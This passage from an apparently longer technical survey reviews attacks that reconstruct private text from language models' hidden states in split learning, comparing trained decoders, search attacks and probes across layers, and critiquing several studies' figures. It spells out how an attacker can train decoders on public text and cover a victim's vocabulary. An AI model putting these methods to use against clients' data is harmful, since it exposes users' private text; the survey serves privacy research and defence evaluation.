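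For a 16-token passage, that adds up to about 40 bits. Predicting the passage from language alone would leave about 71 bits of uncertainty, so the state removes a little over half of it. The estimate is rough because the losses come from training passages and include a small adjustment that keeps the decoder from becoming too confident. It also counts only the information this decoder could extract from the state.

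In a third version of the test, the adapter and decoder had to produce each passage with its words in reverse order. Normal word order helps a language model predict words, so reversing it removes much of that help. ROUGE-L fell only from 0.474 to 0.410, which suggests that most of the matching words didn't depend on the decoder's ability to predict ordinary sentences.

Larger decoders didn't do better either, though one might expect them to if their scores depended mostly on their own knowledge. On another set of Mistral-7B states, Llama decoders with 3 and 8 billion parameters both had a ROUGE-1 of 0.52. Qwen2.5 decoders with 14, 32 and 72 billion scored 0.48, 0.47 and 0.51.

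Averages like these can hide invented details. One passage introduced a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards. Rep2Text recovered the subject and the standard wording of such lists, but it wrote that there were 14 films and that it was the 80th Academy Awards. On short medical summaries, it sometimes added details absent from the original, including an implausible body mass index.

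Li and colleagues showed that such details can come from a verbaliser's own training rather than from the states it reads. They invented a set of people whose favourite foods, sports and so on fitted stereotypes about their names, and trained a target model on these facts. A verbaliser that read the target's states named the right country 72% of the time. They then shuffled the facts among the people and trained the target again. The verbaliser's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the old stereotypes more often than the facts the target had learned.

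They also did the reverse, teaching the verbaliser facts about imaginary people that the target had never seen. The target's states could reveal only the name in the question, yet the verbaliser gave the taught answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were lucky guesses, but most of the higher scores must come from the verbaliser recognising a name in the states and adding what it already knew. Answering questions isn't the same as reconstructing text, but a generating decoder that recovers a name could fill in the rest of a sentence in the same way.

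One way to catch such errors is to run the reconstructed text through the target model and compare the resulting state with the observed one. Vec2Text, an older method for sentence embeddings, trains a second network to use this comparison to correct the text. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to single hidden states and allowed 50 rounds of correction. On 32-token Wikipedia passages, ROUGE-1 stayed at 0.38 for Mistral-7B and fell from 0.37 to 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a last-token state may give the correcting network less useful feedback than the sentence embeddings it was designed for.

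## Decoders tested on unfamiliar text and altered models

A decoder that works well in the attacker's own tests may fail on the victim. The victim's text is private, so the attacker has to train on other text, such as news. The client's layers also change with every step of fine-tuning, while the attacker's copy stays the same. The attacker can't collect new training examples from the changed layers because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a server in split learning can't run its own queries through the client's part of the model.

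### Unfamiliar kinds of text

Chen and colleagues trained their GRU on one dataset at a time, then used it to recover text from the hidden states of LLaMA2-chat-7B while a client fine-tuned that model on a different dataset. The table shows ROUGE-L scores, out of 100, for text recovered from the sixth layer. The maths problems are short word problems from GSM8K.

| Text attacked | Trained on code | Maths problems | PIQA | Wikipedia | News |
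|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 95.8 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 55.2 | 67.5 |
| Maths problems | 70.7 | 93.9 | 74.5 | 91.4 | 88.1 |
| PIQA | 66.9 | 79.1 | 95.0 | 61.9 | 83.9 |
| Wikipedia | 50.4 | 60.2 | 56.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 |
| Sensitive details in news | 39.1 | 52.6 | 42.6 | 75.4 | 97.5 |

When the decoder is trained and tested on the same kind of text, it scores between 91 and 98. Otherwise, the score depends heavily on which texts are paired. Training on news lowers the PIQA score by about 11 points, while training on code lowers it by 28. Two scores in the bottom row are below 50, although Chen and colleagues describe the scores as consistently above that. The bottom row counts only names, dates and similar details, which are harder to recover than ordinary words.

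News was the best general-purpose training text. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) later used the same method and the same collection of news articles, but with a GRU 16 times as wide.

The decoder trained on news recovered Wikipedia text better than the one trained on Wikipedia, scoring 97.0 to 91.4. The lower score may be a misprint, because the table lists 91.41 ± 0.42 both there and for the Wikipedia decoder on maths problems. The maths score looks more suspicious, since the same decoder scored only 55 on code and 62 on PIQA, but the paper doesn't include enough information to tell which, if either, is wrong.

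Decoders trained on other kinds of text have trouble recovering code, and none of those in the table scored above 68 on it. In one example, a user asks for a line of HTML, and the decoder trained on altered news recovers many of the words but not the code. The hidden states still contained much of what it missed. When Chen and colleagues started from the decoder's output and searched for text whose hidden states matched the originals, ROUGE-L on code rose from 65.1 to 86.9.

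How hard code is to recover also depends on the target model. For GPT2-large, a decoder trained on the same altered news scored 88.8 on code and 78.4 on PIQA, whereas the decoder for LLaMA2 scored higher on PIQA than on code. The paper doesn't explain this difference. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the news articles may have included more of the tokens that GPT-2 uses for code.

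### Names missing from the training text

Chen and colleagues built three versions of the news articles to find out what the decoder learns. The marked version keeps the real details, while the other two replace or mask them. A sentence about a swimmer who missed a medal by 0.15 seconds would contain the real name and time in the marked version, different ones in the replaced version, and only labels such as "person" in the masked version.

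| Text attacked | Trained on marked news | Replaced | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive details in news | 97.5 | 95.6 | 74.2 |
| Wikipedia | 97.0 | 95.8 | 88.2 |
| Maths problems | 88.1 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| PIQA | 83.9 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Code | 67.5 | 65.0 | 67.1 |

Replacing the real details lowered the decoder's score on them by only two points, so an attacker doesn't need to know which names the victim uses. Removing them altogether lowered it by 23 points. Masking also lowered the score on Wikipedia, which is full of names and dates, but made almost no difference on PIQA or code.

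The pattern fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the decoder mostly learns what individual tokens look like, rather than a general rule for undoing the model's layers. But the decoder's design makes part of the pattern inevitable, because training never raises the score of a token that doesn't occur in the training text. Even if the hidden states followed a simple general rule, this decoder couldn't apply it to a token it had never seen.

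The masked decoder's score of 74 is less surprising given that LLaMA2 splits numbers into single digits and unfamiliar names into fragments, most of which also occur in ordinary words or in details that the marking software missed. Scoring tokens separately by whether they occurred in training would show how well the decoder recovers unseen tokens. If it recovers very few, the attacker's main task is to cover the victim's vocabulary, which could be as simple as adding lists of surnames, drug names or programming commands to the auxiliary text.

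### How much text the attacker needs

Kugler and colleagues also varied the amount of training text. They trained their position-wise decoder and generator on all of their fan-fiction action stories, then on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the lines. They tested each version on similar stories and on older books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The table shows the percentage of sentences recovered perfectly from BERT's final vectors.

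| Training lines | Position-wise, fan fiction | Position-wise, Gutenberg | Generator, fan fiction | Generator, Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 million | 99.3 | 86.9 | 91.7 | 52.5 |
| 591,000 | 97.7 | 78.4 | 80.5 | 39.3 |
| 59,000 | 79.0 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 14.3 |
| 5,900 | 21.8 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The position-wise decoder did almost as well with a tenth of the training text, and with a hundredth it still recovered four in five fan-fiction sentences. The generator needed far more text. With all the training lines, it scored 39 points lower on the older Gutenberg books than on fan fiction, compared with a 12-point drop for the position-wise decoder. A generator has to learn what sentences usually look like as well as how to read the vectors, and the sentences in old novels are different.

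Some failures are near misses. For example, the position-wise decoder trained on 59,000 lines turned "his inferiors, not his equals" into "his subordinates, not his equals", which scores zero.

Training a decoder on the same kind of text it is tested on can make up for having much less training text. A position-wise decoder trained on 273,000 lines from Gutenberg recovered 91.1% of Gutenberg sentences, more than one trained on about 14 times as much fan fiction. With very little training text, the amount mattered more than the kind. The decoder trained on 2,755 Gutenberg lines recovered 4.2% of Gutenberg sentences, while the one trained on 5,900 lines of fan fiction recovered 9.5%.

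Much of the collapse at the smallest size probably comes from missing vocabulary. The 5,900 lines contain roughly 75,000 words, too few to include most of BERT's 30,522 tokens. The rest may come from short training. Kugler and colleagues used the same settings for every size. If those include the number of passes through the text, the decoder received a thousandth as many updates on the smallest set as on the largest, and more passes might have raised its score.

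### When the client's weights change

Chen and colleagues tested how well a decoder works on a model with altered weights by having the client fine-tune its own layers of LLaMA2 on code for up to 24,000 steps before the attack began. The client then fine-tuned on PIQA with the server as usual. The attacker had trained the decoder only on states from the original model.

| Earlier steps on code | 0 | 4,800 | 9,600 | 14,400 | 19,200 | 24,000 |
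|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 80.5 | 78.0 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 |

The decoder performed no worse, and it also scored 82.3 on Vicuna, a public chat model that other developers fine-tuned from LLaMA2. Both results support the "Not-too-far" assumption for this layer and this kind of text.

It is less clear how far the client's layers moved. The client trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to them. Chen and colleagues measure drift by the overall size (the L2 norm) of those matrices, which grew from 19.6 to 32.9. But LoRA normally starts with half of its matrices set to random numbers and the other half to zero, so the norm is well above zero before the model has changed. A better measure would be how much the hidden states for a fixed set of texts changed. Vicuna is therefore the more convincing test, because it is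 a finished model that people use.

Dong and colleagues found similar results deeper in a model. They trained their T5 translator on states from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 and tested it on Llama 3, an earlier version. It reached a token F1 of 78.6 on the counselling questions, which they describe as close to its score on Llama 3.1. Code remained difficult, with a token F1 of 40.6.

Their search attack was much more sensitive to the same kind of change. It scored about 91 on counselling questions when the victim used Llama 3 and the attacker had the exact weights. When the victim used Llama 3.1 and the attacker had Llama 3, the best score was 31, even after the attacker fine-tuned its copy to imitate the victim's states. Against a medical version of Llama 3, the best score was 43.

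A little algebra suggests why a decoder can tolerate changes that defeat a search. Suppose a linear decoder gives the true token x a lead of m over another token v, and fine-tuning moves the hidden state by δ. The new lead is

m + (wₓ − wᵥ)·δ

where wₓ and wᵥ are the two tokens' rows in the decoder. The output changes only if the shift is large enough, and in the right direction, to cancel the whole lead. A search has to find an input whose states match the shifted ones. If J describes how the early layers respond to small changes in their input, the error e in the search's answer satisfies

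J e ≈ δ

In a direction where the layers shrink differences to a hundredth of their size, the search has to move its answer by 100 times the shift to get a match. That can easily bring the answer closer to the wrong token's embedding.

Some searches are more robust than this. One that Chen and colleagues ran in their drift test scored between 49 and 63, with no downward trend. It was partly a decoder, because it first used a trained network to convert the states into first-layer states.

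### Training without the pretrained weights

Decoders did only slightly worse when a model's weights had drifted from their pretrained values, but much worse when they were trained without the pretrained weights. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a GRU trained on a copy of LLaMA2's early layers without those weights scored about 50 points lower on PIQA, and its Wikipedia score fell from 95.9 to 47.2. For GPT2-large, the PIQA score fell less, from 78.4 to 64.1.

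Even the low scores in that comparison are higher than a fully random copy would produce. If every weight in the copy were random, its state for "river" would be unrelated to the real model's, and a decoder trained on it would be guessing. Yet this decoder scored 85.7 on code against GPT2-large. The copy must have kept something from the real model, most likely the embedding table, since the residual connections would carry the real embeddings even through random layers. If so, the comparison shows what the pretrained layers add to a known embedding table, and an attacker with neither would do much worse.

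Chen and colleagues also tested a decoder for images. They trained it to rebuild pictures of dogs from the sixth layer of ViT-large, a transformer for images, and used it while a client fine-tuned the model to classify dog breeds. The rebuilt pictures got markedly worse as fine-tuning went on. In contrast, two passes of fine-tuning on PIQA barely affected a decoder for RoBERTa-large, a language model of similar size. Chen and colleagues suggest that the "Not-too-far" assumption may hold only for language models.

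The difference may come partly from the type of output. A text decoder picks a token from a fixed list, so its score doesn't change until another token ranks above the correct one. A picture decoder outputs a brightness for every pixel, so even a slight shift in the hidden states adds to its error. The image model's states may therefore have moved no further than the language model's. The test included only one model of each kind, so the contrast is a reason for caution in applying the assumption to images, but weak evidence about transformers in general.

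### A study that found little to recover

Yao and Li reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?* They tested GPT-2, OPT, Llama, Qwen and OpenChat and found that a curious server usually couldn't reconstruct the client's text. In their main tests, the client held only the embeddings and one transformer layer, which should make the attack easy. The table shows the percentage of tokens recovered from Wikipedia text when the client fine-tuned all of its weights.

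| Target model | First training step | Second training step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6 | 0.4 |
| OPT | 43.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 | 36.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 | 19.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 11.7 | 1.2 |

Yao and Li's attacker, like Chen and colleagues', knew the model's architecture, pretrained weights and hidden states, but used a different attack. Yao and Li ruled out trained decoders without running one. They argued that the server would need text similar to the client's, and that a server with such text would already have breached the client's privacy. Chen and colleagues' results contradict the first point. Their decoder recovered most of the PIQA questions after training on a news archive, which reveals nothing about what a particular client wrote.

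Yao and Li ran only a search attack called UnSplit, which they adapted for language models. It starts with random input embeddings and the pretrained weights, then alternates between adjusting the embeddings and adjusting the weights to bring the resulting states closer to the observed ones. Finally, for each recovered vector, it picks the token with the nearest embedding.

The search was weak even at the first step, when the client's weights were identical to the public ones. It recovered only 36% of the tokens from Llama 2's first layer. The GRU recovered most of the text from the sixth layer of the chat version.

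The collapse at the second step probably happened because the attack damaged its own copy of the model. The client's training can't be the cause, since one step at the learning rate Yao and Li used changes each weight by only about 0.000005. The attack's learning rate for the weights was 200 times the client's, and it applied many more steps. One layer of Llama 2 also has about 202 million weights, while a batch of four 1,024-token texts gives the attacker only about 17 million numbers to match, so many combinations of wrong text and wrong weights will fit. In the second step on Llama 2, the search matched the observed states closely but got over 99% of the tokens wrong. Lowering the weights' learning rate tenfold didn't help, and Yao and Li don't report trying the attack with the pretrained weights held fixed.

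Their test of text length also suggests that the search limits recovery, rather than missing information in the states. At the second step on GPT-2, the search recovered over 80% of the tokens when texts were limited to 128 tokens, and under 1% when the limit was 256. GPT-2 has causal attention, so apart from the randomness of dropout, the first 128 states are the same whether or not the text continues, and longer text can't have removed information from them. An attacker could discard the later states and run the search on the first 128.

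Yao and Li blame dropout for much of the failure, and they have good evidence that it affected the search. When they switched dropout off, accuracy at the second step rose to over 80% on GPT-2 and over 50% on OPT. They also report that the first layer's output in GPT-2 has a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with its input, far lower than in the image models they checked. This shows little about what a decoder could recover, because rotating a vector by 90 degrees reduces its cosine similarity with the original to zero without losing any information.

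The choice of attack therefore explains most of the disagreement. Yao and Li show that one search fails under realistic training conditions, but they also conclude, without supporting results, that trained inverse networks are ineffective. The two studies also used different text lengths and split points. Training a GRU on GPT-2's first layer and running it on the same second-step states would resolve most of the remaining disagreement.

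The disagreement matters because Yao and Li base a defence on their results. They advise clients to run the first training step on public text and then switch to private data. This may stop their version of UnSplit, but one step is unlikely to affect a decoder that still worked after 24,000 steps of fine-tuning.

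## Recovery from early, middle and late layers

Most of the scores so far come from a single layer. Several studies have instead trained decoders at successive layers and plotted the scores against depth. Recovery usually falls in deeper layers, but the size of the drop varies between studies. In some the score declines slightly, in one it falls to nothing, and in another it rises again near the end of the model.

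### Why deeper states are harder to decode

The residual connection carries a token's embedding upwards, and each layer adds something to it. A rough calculation suggests that these additions don't obscure the embedding enough to explain a decline in recovery, though that would be the simplest explanation. Suppose each of 32 layers adds a vector as long as the embedding, in a random direction. The cosine similarity between the final state and the embedding would then be about 0.17 (1/√33). In 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 32,000 random wrong embeddings would reach only about 0.06, so the right token would still be easy to identify.

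A transformer's last layer scores each possible next token by comparing the hidden state with a vector for that token, so the layers before it have to move the state towards the vectors of likely next tokens, rather than in random directions. GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors for its input embeddings and its output scores, so the embedding nearest to one of its final states tends to be that of the model's guess at the next token, not the current one.

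Attention also adds information about other words in the text. This information varies with context, so a decoder needs more training examples to learn which parts of the state to ignore. A decoder trained on late states can still recover the current token if the state encodes its identity in another direction, but this is harder than recovering it from early states.

### Probes of token identity

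Researchers studying how language models work measured this decline before the recent privacy studies did. They use small classifiers called probes, which are much the same as position-wise decoders. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) tested BERT, which has 12 layers, with two methods. The first, which needed no training, picked the token whose input embedding was most similar to the hidden state. BERT's states stayed close to their input embeddings up to layer 4, after which the share of tokens this method identified fell roughly linearly.

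The second method trained classifiers on the states, and these could still identify most tokens throughout the model. Much of the decline under the first method therefore came from states moving away from the embedding table, not from losing the token. The paper also cautions against reading too much into the classifiers' success, since a state can identify its token and still consist mostly of information about other words.

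*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) measured how far small input changes move BERT's hidden states at each layer. For 500 texts, it swapped a token for one of the five alternatives that changed the input least. The size of the shift varied more in deeper layers. This fits the idea that context increasingly determines how much a token affects the states, but the size of the shift doesn't by itself show whether a decoder could tell the two tokens apart.

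*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) probed two larger models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. It trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of general text to recover five tokens from each hidden state: the current one, the three before it and the one after. Each of the five had a separate probe for the embeddings, each of the 32 layers and the final output, for a total of 170 probes per model.

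At the last token of a name, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower", the probes' accuracy dropped for both that token and the ones before it. Other tokens in the same test set showed no such drop. The paper calls this "erasure" and takes it as a sign that the model has combined the name's tokens into a single item, much as if the whole name were an entry in its vocabulary.

Average scores can therefore mislead, because names are often what an attacker wants most. But a linear probe may not be enough to establish "erasure". If the state now represents the whole name, a decoder that had learned how the name is represented could recover "Tower" from it, even though a linear probe trained on the single token can't. Słowikowski and Majewski's search attack on GPT-2's last layer made the fewest mistakes on names, technical terms and digits. This suggests that late states can keep names in a form linear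 probes miss, though the models and texts differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### Decoders trained at each layer

Qin and colleagues trained GRU decoders at a range of split points in six models. The decoders learned from PIQA's validation questions and were tested on the training questions being used to fine-tune the target models, so the test text was new to the decoders but similar to their training text. ROUGE-L was above 0.9 in shallow layers, especially for LLaMA2-chat-7B and ChatGLM3-6B, and generally fell with depth.

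The scores were lower for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. Qin and colleagues conclude that models trained to fill in masked words leak less from their intermediate layers than models trained to predict the next word. This is doubtful because Kugler and colleagues recovered almost every sentence perfectly from BERT's final vectors when they trained on millions of lines of text, but only about a fifth when they trained on 5,900 lines. PIQA's validation set has only about 1,900 questions. BERT-large's low scores could therefore be largely due to too little training text, and this shortage would affect models differently if some have states that are easier to learn from.

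The sixth model, FLAN-T5, is a version of T5. The attack always received the final states of FLAN-T5's encoder, and only the decoder layer varied, so its curve can't be compared with those of the other five models.

In a second test, on LLaMA2 alone, Qin and colleagues compared attacks over a range of fairly shallow split points. As the split point moved deeper, the GRU's score declined slightly, while a search attack's score fell from over 60 to 20. The GRU trained without the pretrained weights improved, which the paper doesn't explain. The information in the states can't have increased, so the later states must have suited that decoder better for some other reason.

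Cunningham measured a much steeper decline in Mistral 7B, which has the same number of layers and width as LLaMA2-7B. The decoder was a token-wise MLP with two intermediate layers, tested on held-out examples. The table shows how often the decoder ranked the correct token first and how often it ranked it in the top five.

| Layers before the split | First choice | First five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% | 62.0% |
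| 4 | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 44.8% | 56.6% |
| 8 | 34.8% | 46.2% |

The decoder had about 78 million weights but only about 880 training examples, each a single hidden state with its token. It therefore saw at most about 880 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which probably limited its score at every depth. After two layers, allowing five guesses instead of one added only 3 points, as one would expect if most of the tokens it missed on the first guess had never appeared in training. After six layers, the extra guesses added 12 points, so the right token was often close to the top of the decoder's ranking.

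Cunningham reports that scores varied by about 10 points between runs, because the test had only 221 examples. That variation is too small to explain the drop from 58.8% to 34.8%, but it could easily explain the smaller steps between. Cunningham also calls the results a lower bound and expects more training text to raise them. The GRU that Qin and colleagues trained on news supports this, with a ROUGE-L of about 83 after six layers of LLaMA2. The models, texts and scores differ, but the two models are similar enough that such a wide gap probably comes more from the decoders' training than from what the states contain.

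### A curve that falls to zero

Ramesh and colleagues report the most dramatic decline. They trained a token-wise MLP at each split of GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, and at splits throughout Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their privacy score is

privacy = (1 − share of tokens recovered) × 100

For the GPT-2 models, the score stayed near 0 over the first 40% of the layers, rose sharply at about 80% and reached 100 beyond 90%. The researchers conclude that almost no information about the input can be recovered from states this deep.

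A score of exactly 100 is hard to believe, because it means that the decoder got no tokens right. Cunningham estimates that a decoder that ignored the states and always returned the most common token would get 3% to 5% right. Training with cross-entropy should teach a decoder to do at least that well, even if the states were pure noise.

The labels probably explain this. Ramesh and colleagues call the plotted quantity a "normalized" privacy score, although their formula only converts a share into a percentage. If they also rescaled each curve so that its lowest point became 0 and its highest became 100, the deepest split would score 100 whatever its accuracy. The paper doesn't make clear whether they did, so the curves are better evidence of where recovery falls than of how much it falls.

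It is also unclear whether they tested the decoders on new text. They evaluated each one "on the same representation distribution" as its training data, which could mean new examples of the same kind or the training examples themselves. They mention no held-out set, and their recovery formula uses the same symbol for the number of test examples and the number of training examples. If they tested on the training text, the high recovery at shallow splits may be partly memorisation. The failure at deep splits would then be even stranger, because a decoder can usually memorise some of its training examples.

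The privacy curve for Llama-3-8B instead rises steeply in the early layers, levels off in the middle and reaches 100 at the last split. But this graph has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 0.1 to 1 looks as large as one from 10 to 100. The steep early rise could therefore represent a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

In another experiment in the same paper, Ramesh and colleagues added a small random change to GPT-2's hidden states at a deep split and measured the resulting change in the final layer. On average, it was between 1.04 and 1.89 times as large as the original change. So later layers don't generally shrink the differences between states, which is some evidence against the idea that they destroy the input. They might still shrink the particular differences that distinguish one token from another, but Słowikowski and Majewski's 88% token accuracy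 from the last layer of GPT-2 Small suggests that they don't shrink those too far for a decoder to recover most tokens.

### A curve that rises again

Shu and colleagues used a decoder that generates text to attack hidden states from early, middle and late blocks, and found that recovery did not fall steadily with depth. They also attacked the outputs of the two parts inside each block. They don't name the measure they used to score recovery.

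| Block | After attention | After the MLP | Whole block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 45 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

In Shu and colleagues' plot for GPT-2, the score also fluctuates with depth, rising, then falling, then rising again. They conclude that states near the input or output are the easiest to invert.

The rise near the output may come from the model's own predictions. A late state at one position contains a prediction of the next token, which is often correct. A decoder with access to the whole sequence can combine this prediction with the information about that token in the next position's state. A token-wise MLP can't do this because it processes each state separately. Recovery could therefore rise with one decoder and fall with the other on the same model, although nobody seems to have tested this by running both on the same states.

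The low scores after the MLP suggest that the residual connection matters for recovery. If Shu and colleagues recorded the MLP's output before the model added it back to the running sum, the recording would lack the token embedding, which the residual connection carries past the MLP. Recovery would then be poor from the MLP's output and good from the whole block, as the table shows. The paper doesn't specify where they took the measurement.

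### What the height of a curve means

A high score on unseen text is direct evidence that the states contain the input. A trained decoder's loss even gives a minimum for the amount of information. If H is the uncertainty about a token before anyone sees its state, and L is the decoder's average loss on new text, then

information about the token ≥ H − L

Suppose H is 7 nats and the decoder's loss is 1 nat at layer 6 and 4 nats at layer 30. The state then holds at least 6 nats about its token at layer 6 and at least 3 at layer 30. It might hold 6 at both, because the formula gives only a minimum. A decoder's failure therefore can't show that the information is gone. More training text or a better design might lower the loss at layer 30 from the same states.

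Both Ramesh and colleagues and Shu and colleagues discuss their results in terms of information theory. Each layer computes its states entirely from those of the layer before, so the full set of states can never gain information about the text from one layer to the next. Ramesh and colleagues correctly note that their falling curves are consistent with this rule, but a flat curve would be too, because the rule doesn't require any loss. A 2025 proof that different prompts almost always produce different states suggests that very little is lost.

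The rule also applies only to the full set of states. A single position's state can gain information about its own token from context, just as "the nurse gave the" makes "patient" more likely. So even in theory, the curves for token-wise decoders don't have to fall.

Shu and colleagues tried to measure the information directly by sorting the numbers in the states into bins and counting how often each combination of bins occurred with each input. Their estimate rose in the middle of the model and then fell. The information in the full set of states cannot increase through the model, so any rise in an estimate that includes all of them must come from the binning. Such estimates are also unreliable for long vectors, because almost every combination of bins occurs only once.

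### Decoders used at a layer they weren't trained on

An attacker may have a decoder for the wrong layer, for example if they don't know where the client splits the model. Qin and colleagues trained decoders on the output of layers 5, 10 and 15 of LLaMA2 and also tested each one on other layers. Each decoder worked best near the layer it was trained on, and those trained on deeper layers lost less performance when the layer changed.

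*On Identifiability in Transformers*, the 2019 study of BERT, found the same pattern. A classifier trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, while classifiers trained on later layers transferred well to earlier ones. The paper suggests that how a state represents its token changes with depth.

One simple explanation for the asymmetry is that each layer adds to a running sum. Moving a linear decoder from layer 5 to layer 10 shifts the states it reads, as fine-tuning does, by everything that layers 6 to 10 have added. The decoder wasn't trained on those additions, so they can cancel the true token's lead. A decoder trained at layer 10 has to learn rows for which the additions make little difference, so their absence at layer 5 hardly affects it.

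This result weakens one of Cunningham's proposed precautions, which is to change the split point between sessions so that an attacker needs a separate decoder for every depth. A few decoders trained at deep layers might cover most depths. The attacker may also be able to work out the split point because, as Cunningham notes, the typical size of the numbers in a hidden state may reveal its depth.

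### How sensitive each component is

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) examines which components inside a transformer block make inversion hard, whereas a depth curve treats each block as a unit. The paper uses "layers" to mean these components, such as the normalisation steps, the attention matrices and the MLP's activation function. It covers the first five blocks of four small models, so its results are about types of component, not early versus late layers.

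If a small error in a component's output corresponds to a large error in its input, an attacker working backwards will struggle to get past it. Fan and Wang try to capture this with a perturbation amplification factor (PAF):

PAF = average over random δ of Σᵢ ‖J‖ |cos θᵢ| / √(σᵢ + 1)

Here δ is a random change to the output, and the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. The σᵢ are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, which measure how strongly the component stretches or shrinks changes in different directions. The θᵢ are the angles between δJᵀ and those directions. Fan and Wang interpret a high factor as resistance to inversion.

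The factor varied widely, from 0.116 to 5.281 in Falcon3-1B. The first normalisation step scored 7.501 in Qwen3-0.6B but only 0.328 in Falcon3-1B. Components of the same type scored similarly across blocks, except sometimes in the first block. Activation functions scored low in all four models, and Fan and Wang call them weak links that make inversion easier.

However, the formula seems to measure nearly the opposite of what they intend. If a component multiplies a single number by 0.1, an error of 0.01 in its output corresponds to an error of 0.1 in its input, but the theorem behind the factor limits the input error to about 0.001. This component's factor is about 0.1, while a component that multiplies by 10 has a factor of about 1, even though it is far easier to invert accurately. An activation function whose output has levelled off also has a low factor, even though many different inputs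 then give nearly the same output.

Fan and Wang's own check supports the same conclusion. They removed one component at a time and reran a search attack. They expected the attack to do better without a high-factor component, which would give a positive correlation between a component's factor and the attack's ROUGE-L score after its removal. The correlations they report are negative in all four models, from −0.59 to −0.81. If those signs are right, removing high-factor components made recovery worse, so those components had been helping the attacker.

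The factor also leaves out the residual connections, which carry each component's input around it and add it to the component's output. A component can therefore lose most of its input without the block losing anything. Working out how hard a whole block is to invert would require the response of the sum, which could be quite different from the response of any of its parts.

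## What proofs and search attacks show about the information left

A depth curve can fall because the model discards information about the text, or because it keeps the information in a form the decoder can't read. The second explanation has strong support from a proof published in 2025 and from attacks that search for the text by running the model itself.

### A proof that different texts give different states

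In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that a transformer almost never gives two different texts the same hidden state. A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. The theorem concerns the last token's state after the last layer, which is a demanding case because a single vector has to distinguish every possible text.

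The theorem applies to models with causal attention, a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. Training must start from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and run for a finite number of gradient-descent steps. Every part of the model must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness in which, near each point, a power series gives the function's exact value. Softmax, layer normalisation and GELU qualify, but ReLU doesn't, because its graph has a corner at zero.

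For two fixed texts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the final state when the model's weights are θ. The squared distance between the two states is

d(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

The texts collide if d(θ) is zero. Because d is real-analytic, it is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. One choice of weights that separates the texts is enough to show that d isn't zero everywhere. If the last tokens differ, weights that switch off the layers separate the texts, because the final state is then just the last token's embedding and position. If only earlier tokens differ, one attention head can copy the first differing token into the last position.

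A toy model with a single weight w shows why this is enough. Suppose it gives two texts the states w and w². They collide only if w is 0 or 1, and a number drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of being either. The same reasoning applies to each pair of texts in a model with billions of weights. There are finitely many pairs up to the maximum length, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

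Nikolaou and colleagues show that the chance of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of training steps, whatever the training text. This is because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume, apart from exceptions that themselves have no volume.

The result also covers the full set of states at any earlier layer. If two texts produced identical states after layer 6, the remaining layers would compute the same final state for both, which the theorem rules out.

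### Where the proof stops

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. At 16-bit precision, a state in Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 bits. An arbitrary token takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible texts than states, and some texts must share a final state. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, and ordinary language is predictable enough to need far fewer bits per token. This limit doesn't affect an attacker who has one state per token, because the number of states grows with the text.

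The theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum distance either. Two states could differ only in the tenth decimal place, and a little noise would hide the difference. Someone could also build an exception by hand, for example by giving two vocabulary entries exactly the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other doesn't change any state. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with AdamW, which computes its steps differently.

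Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and a mixed collection, then compared the last-token states of all five billion pairs. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The table shows the smallest distance between any two prompts for three of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
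|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

The smallest distance between hidden states grows with depth, but this alone doesn't show that later layers keep information. Hidden states also tend to get larger with depth, which increases the distances between them even if they become no easier to tell apart. Dividing each distance by the typical size of a state at that layer would make the comparison across layers fairer.

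Prompts drawn at random are rarely alike, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a harder test. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's and added every vocabulary token to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions. This test is more relevant to an attacker, who may know every token except the last.

### SipIt recovers one token at a time

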